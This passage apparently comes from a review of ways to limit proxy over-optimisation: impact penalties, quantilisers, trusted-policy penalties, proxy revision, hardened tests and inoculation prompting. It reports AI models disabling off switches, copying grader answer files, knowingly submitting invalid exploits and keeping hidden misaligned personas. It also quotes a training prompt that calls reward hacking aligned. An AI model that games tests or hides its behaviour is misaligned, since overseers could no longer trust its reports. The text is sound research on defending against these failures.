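A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can restore the baseline exactly, failed this test. The robot can't restore it after either push because it ends up on the other side of the box, so both routes get the full penalty and the robot takes the short one.

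Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with other goals that the robot might have had. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses the reward

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could go on to earn under another reward function i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two other reward functions. An action changes what the robot could earn from 10 to 4 under the first and from 6 to 7 under the second, compared with doing nothing. The sizes of these changes, 6 and 1, add up to 7. Dividing by 16, the total it could earn after doing nothing, gives about 0.44. Multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.29, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

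The designers don't have to choose these other rewards well. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to protect the box. A box stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. The penalty also applies to gains in ability, because a robot that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost anything. In their test, a robot using the simplest version of the method still disabled the switch, because that version looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

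Too much caution can keep the robot in these grid worlds from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the game, so the robot can no longer earn anything under the other rewards, and the fraction in the formula becomes 1. Finishing is then worth 1 − λ, so the robot never finishes if λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ while a system is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

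### Choosing a baseline

A side effect is a difference from how things would otherwise have been, which is hard to specify. Using the robot's starting state as the baseline is the obvious choice, but it can lead the robot to prevent changes it would not have caused. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The robot only had to cross the room, but it took the sushi off the belt because once the customer had eaten it, the world could never return to its starting state.

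Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but can lead the robot to undo its own work. In a second test, a vase was about to fall off a belt, and the robot earned a reward for rescuing it. The robot took the vase off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted.

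Both teams prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is then penalized only once for an action and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. This worked in the sushi, vase and box worlds, provided that the measure of change was good. The comparison also requires a forecast of later effects, since a vase that the robot has just put on a belt is still intact.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless, though. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car with doing nothing as its baseline would not be penalized for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but the designer has to think of it, and a different task would need a different one.

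In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete objective, a perfect impact penalty would stop the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. If the proxy values the other attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In their imaginary feed, the robot would stop when the spare budget ran out, leaving true utility at 19.5 instead of 14.1. They admit that it is hard to make a robot leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

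### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* in 2016 to limit how hard a system optimises. The designer starts with ordinary behaviour, such as what human operators do, and ranks the actions in it by the proxy. The system then picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose people take some action with probability p. If the action is in the top-scoring fraction q, the quantiliser takes it with probability p/q, and otherwise never. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If q is 1% and ordinary actions lead to disaster once in 100,000 times, the quantiliser causes a disaster at most once in 1,000 times. The rate gets that high only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such limit, and will take that action every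 time even if it is disastrous.

The limit costs performance. Suppose that the proxy scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10:

| Rule for choosing | Average proxy score | Highest possible rate of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 10% | 118 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1% | 127 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top 0.01% | 140 | 1 in 10 |
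| Best of a million actions | 149 | No useful limit |

Going from the top 1% to the top 0.01% adds 13 points but makes the limit on harm a hundred times weaker. Some of those points may be worthless because the measure is flawed.

The guarantee also requires the system to choose between whole plans, not individual steps. If it picks from the top 10% separately at each of five steps, a particular sequence of steps can become 100,000 times as likely as before, which removes the protection in this example. And the method can't find a good plan that nobody would ever have tried, which is often what people want from a powerful system.

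Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments on reward models, also limits how much more likely any given answer can become. Picking the best of 100 answers makes an answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single sample, the same limit as a quantiliser with q at 1%.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback already penalise them for moving away from the model they started with. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, explains why this helps and proposes a better penalty. People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in familiar behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. This correlation failed in Pan and colleagues' simulation when a car stopped permanently on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever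 do.

Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a trusted policy, such as typical human driving. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the trusted one, and G its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved. If r is 0.8, g is 1.2 and χ² is 2.25, the true gain is at least 0.375. If further optimization raises g to 1.5 and χ² to 9, the lower bound falls to −0.375, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed.

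The KL divergence in the usual penalty grows much more slowly than χ² as behaviour becomes more unusual. If a policy does only things that it used to do a tenth of the time, the KL divergence is 2.3 and χ² is 9. If it used to do them a thousandth of the time, the KL divergence is 6.9 and χ² is 999. A χ² penalty therefore discourages very unusual behaviour far more strongly.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that a policy leads to, as well as its choices in each one. A program that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at every dose makes nearly the same choices as a good one, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. In their version of this simulation, the proxy puts more weight on saving money on insulin, and the true reward reflects health. The true rewards in three simulations, where numbers closer to zero are better, were:

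| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Each penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. The χ² penalty also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The best pandemic policy was presumably very different from the trusted one, and the penalty discourages differences whether they make a policy better or worse. For chatbots, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the usual penalty.

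These results are for each penalty at its best strength, which a developer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess. According to the theory, the penalty should be lighter when r is higher, and she could estimate r by asking people to judge a sample of ordinary behaviour. The trusted policy also has to be a good one, since a program that stayed close to hospitals' past spending decisions would have repeated the bias against Black patients.

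### Stopping early and revising the proxy

If a proxy helps at first and does harm later, people can stop the system in between. Neth suggests building the best proxy available, optimising it until things start to get worse, and then stopping to look for a better one. This requires far less than measuring true utility, since people only have to know whether it is rising or falling. But even that can be hard to tell when the effects are slow, and the system may not be the cause of a decline. If a feed's users become unhappier during an election campaign, for example, the cause may be the campaign rather than the ranking. The system must also let people switch it off.

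Karwowski and colleagues' *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* suggests stopping training early, and its geometric picture of proxies offers a way to do so without measuring the true reward. In that picture, the true reward can start to fall only when the system has to turn at a boundary. A developer who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's can work out whether each turn might lower the true reward, and stop at the first one that might. In the imaginary feed, the first turn comes when the spare budget runs out, so stopping there gives up only the last half-point of possible improvement.

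Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prefer changing the proxy to stopping the robot. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and gives the robot a new proxy. If the robot can waste resources, the safest choice in their model is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a great deal of one thing for a tiny gain in another. If it wastes nothing, the person can guarantee progress by always including in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most, provided that the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up, a condition Wiener's factory owner would also have needed.

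They get the best result by combining revision with a perfect impact penalty. In each round, the proxy covers only the attribute that gives the most utility for its cost and the one that gives the least, and the robot leaves everything else alone. Applied to the feed, where A is revenue, B is engagement quality, C is diversity and D is well-being, this works out as follows:

| Round | Proxy | A, B, C, D | True utility |
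|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 16 |
| 1 | A + C | 5.48, 2, 5.48, 6 | 18.95 |
| 2 | B + D | 5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47 | 19.90 |
| 3 | A + B | 5, 5, 5.48, 4.47 | 19.95 |
| 4 | C + D | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

Four simple proxies reach the best possible state, which no single one of them could do.

Neth objects that this needs measurements people don't have. The second round puts well-being in the proxy, but the designer originally left it out because she couldn't measure it. She would also have to know how much each attribute contributes to true utility, and hold constant things she may be unable to observe. Neth doubts that she would need a proxy if she could do all that. The guarantee fails for this reason, but Neth accepts that changing a proxy sometimes helps. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero, its staff only had to know that the old weight was promoting bad posts.

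### Tests that are harder to exploit

Developers often train language model agents with automatic tests, and they can limit the harm from flawed tests by removing the loopholes. Thaman measured how much this helps. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, but it found a file of answers meant for the grading program in the folder and copied them. When Thaman put such files out of its reach, o3 did the task as intended.

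Thaman's full set of changes also checked each step, randomised intermediate results, rejected badly formed answers and protected the scoring files. Across 13 models, the rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models could evidently do most of the work they had been avoiding. Thaman modelled the original set-up on common practice, so similar changes to many existing tests could probably reduce shortcuts with as little effect on the success rate.

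Asking agents to produce valid results may be much less effective. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and 57.1% of the runs involved reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results reduced this share by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

People can't think of every loophole, so *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes using models to find them. One model tries to pass a test without doing the task, and a second patches the test to block the exploit. A third checks that a legitimate solution still passes, since a test that rejected everything would block exploits but also reject correct work. The patches go into a shared pool, so a fix for one task can protect others.

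Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, some of which the monitoring may already have missed.

### Permission to cheat

Some loopholes will remain, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training that rewards cheating can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. When developers can't make the reward match their instructions, they can use inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions to allow the hack, or even ask for it, during training and removes that permission afterward. A model that cheats when asked to is following instructions, so the reward shouldn't teach it to deceive people or ignore what they want. *Shallow Beliefs* uses one prompt that describes the training as partly a search for weak tests and includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

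Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea by fine-tuning small models on flawed examples. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after this training than before. It had apparently learned to write code and follow instructions without learning to cheat. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews.

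Changing one word of the prompt can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues found that the more a prompt made the model misbehave before training, the better it usually protected the model, so developers can screen prompts in advance. This check failed for one model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

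*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced the broad misalignment in MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments by 75–90%. Anthropic has since used the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). Inoculation works less well against the hacking itself. Although two small models in *Countdown-Code* cheated nearly all the time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the prompt, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites later work that found only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

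Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehaviour may remain and reappear when the right cue is present. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When they used that format and asked the model its name, it said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most training runs. But when they restored that prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

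They also revisited the control in which models are trained on conversations where a user asks for insecure code for a security class. GPT-4.1 seemed fine after this training, but when they presented unrelated questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Unlike the models in most of these experiments, Anthropic's models learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning, which may help. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that told them to be truthful about everything else. When tested with that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning as well as answers reduced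 the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the 75–90% reduction without the training prompt, so their result doesn't rule out a hidden trigger. A developer who uses inoculation knows the training prompt, so she can at least test the finished model with it, its opposite and other prompts that share a few words with it.

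### Narrow and general-purpose systems

Impact penalties suit a narrow system with few possible states and a safe way of doing nothing, such as a robot in a warehouse. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much more complicated than a grid world. An agent that answers emails has no obvious baseline, since ignoring a message can do as much harm as sending one. Software that only predicts, like the hospital's, has no actions to penalise, and revising the label was the useful remedy there.

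Quantilisers and penalties for leaving a trusted policy need a record of acceptable behaviour. An insulin program could use doctors' past decisions, and a language model could use its own starting version. A petrol station's pricing program could stay close to the prices that people used to set, which would limit the harm to drivers. But its owner would lose profit, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

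Inoculation works only on a model that can understand permission. The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment learned only a table of profits, so telling them that collusion was allowed would have had no effect. Hardened tests matter most for agents that can read files and run programs, because those agents can tamper with their own scoring. Developers can't list everything such an agent might do, but they can control which files it can open.
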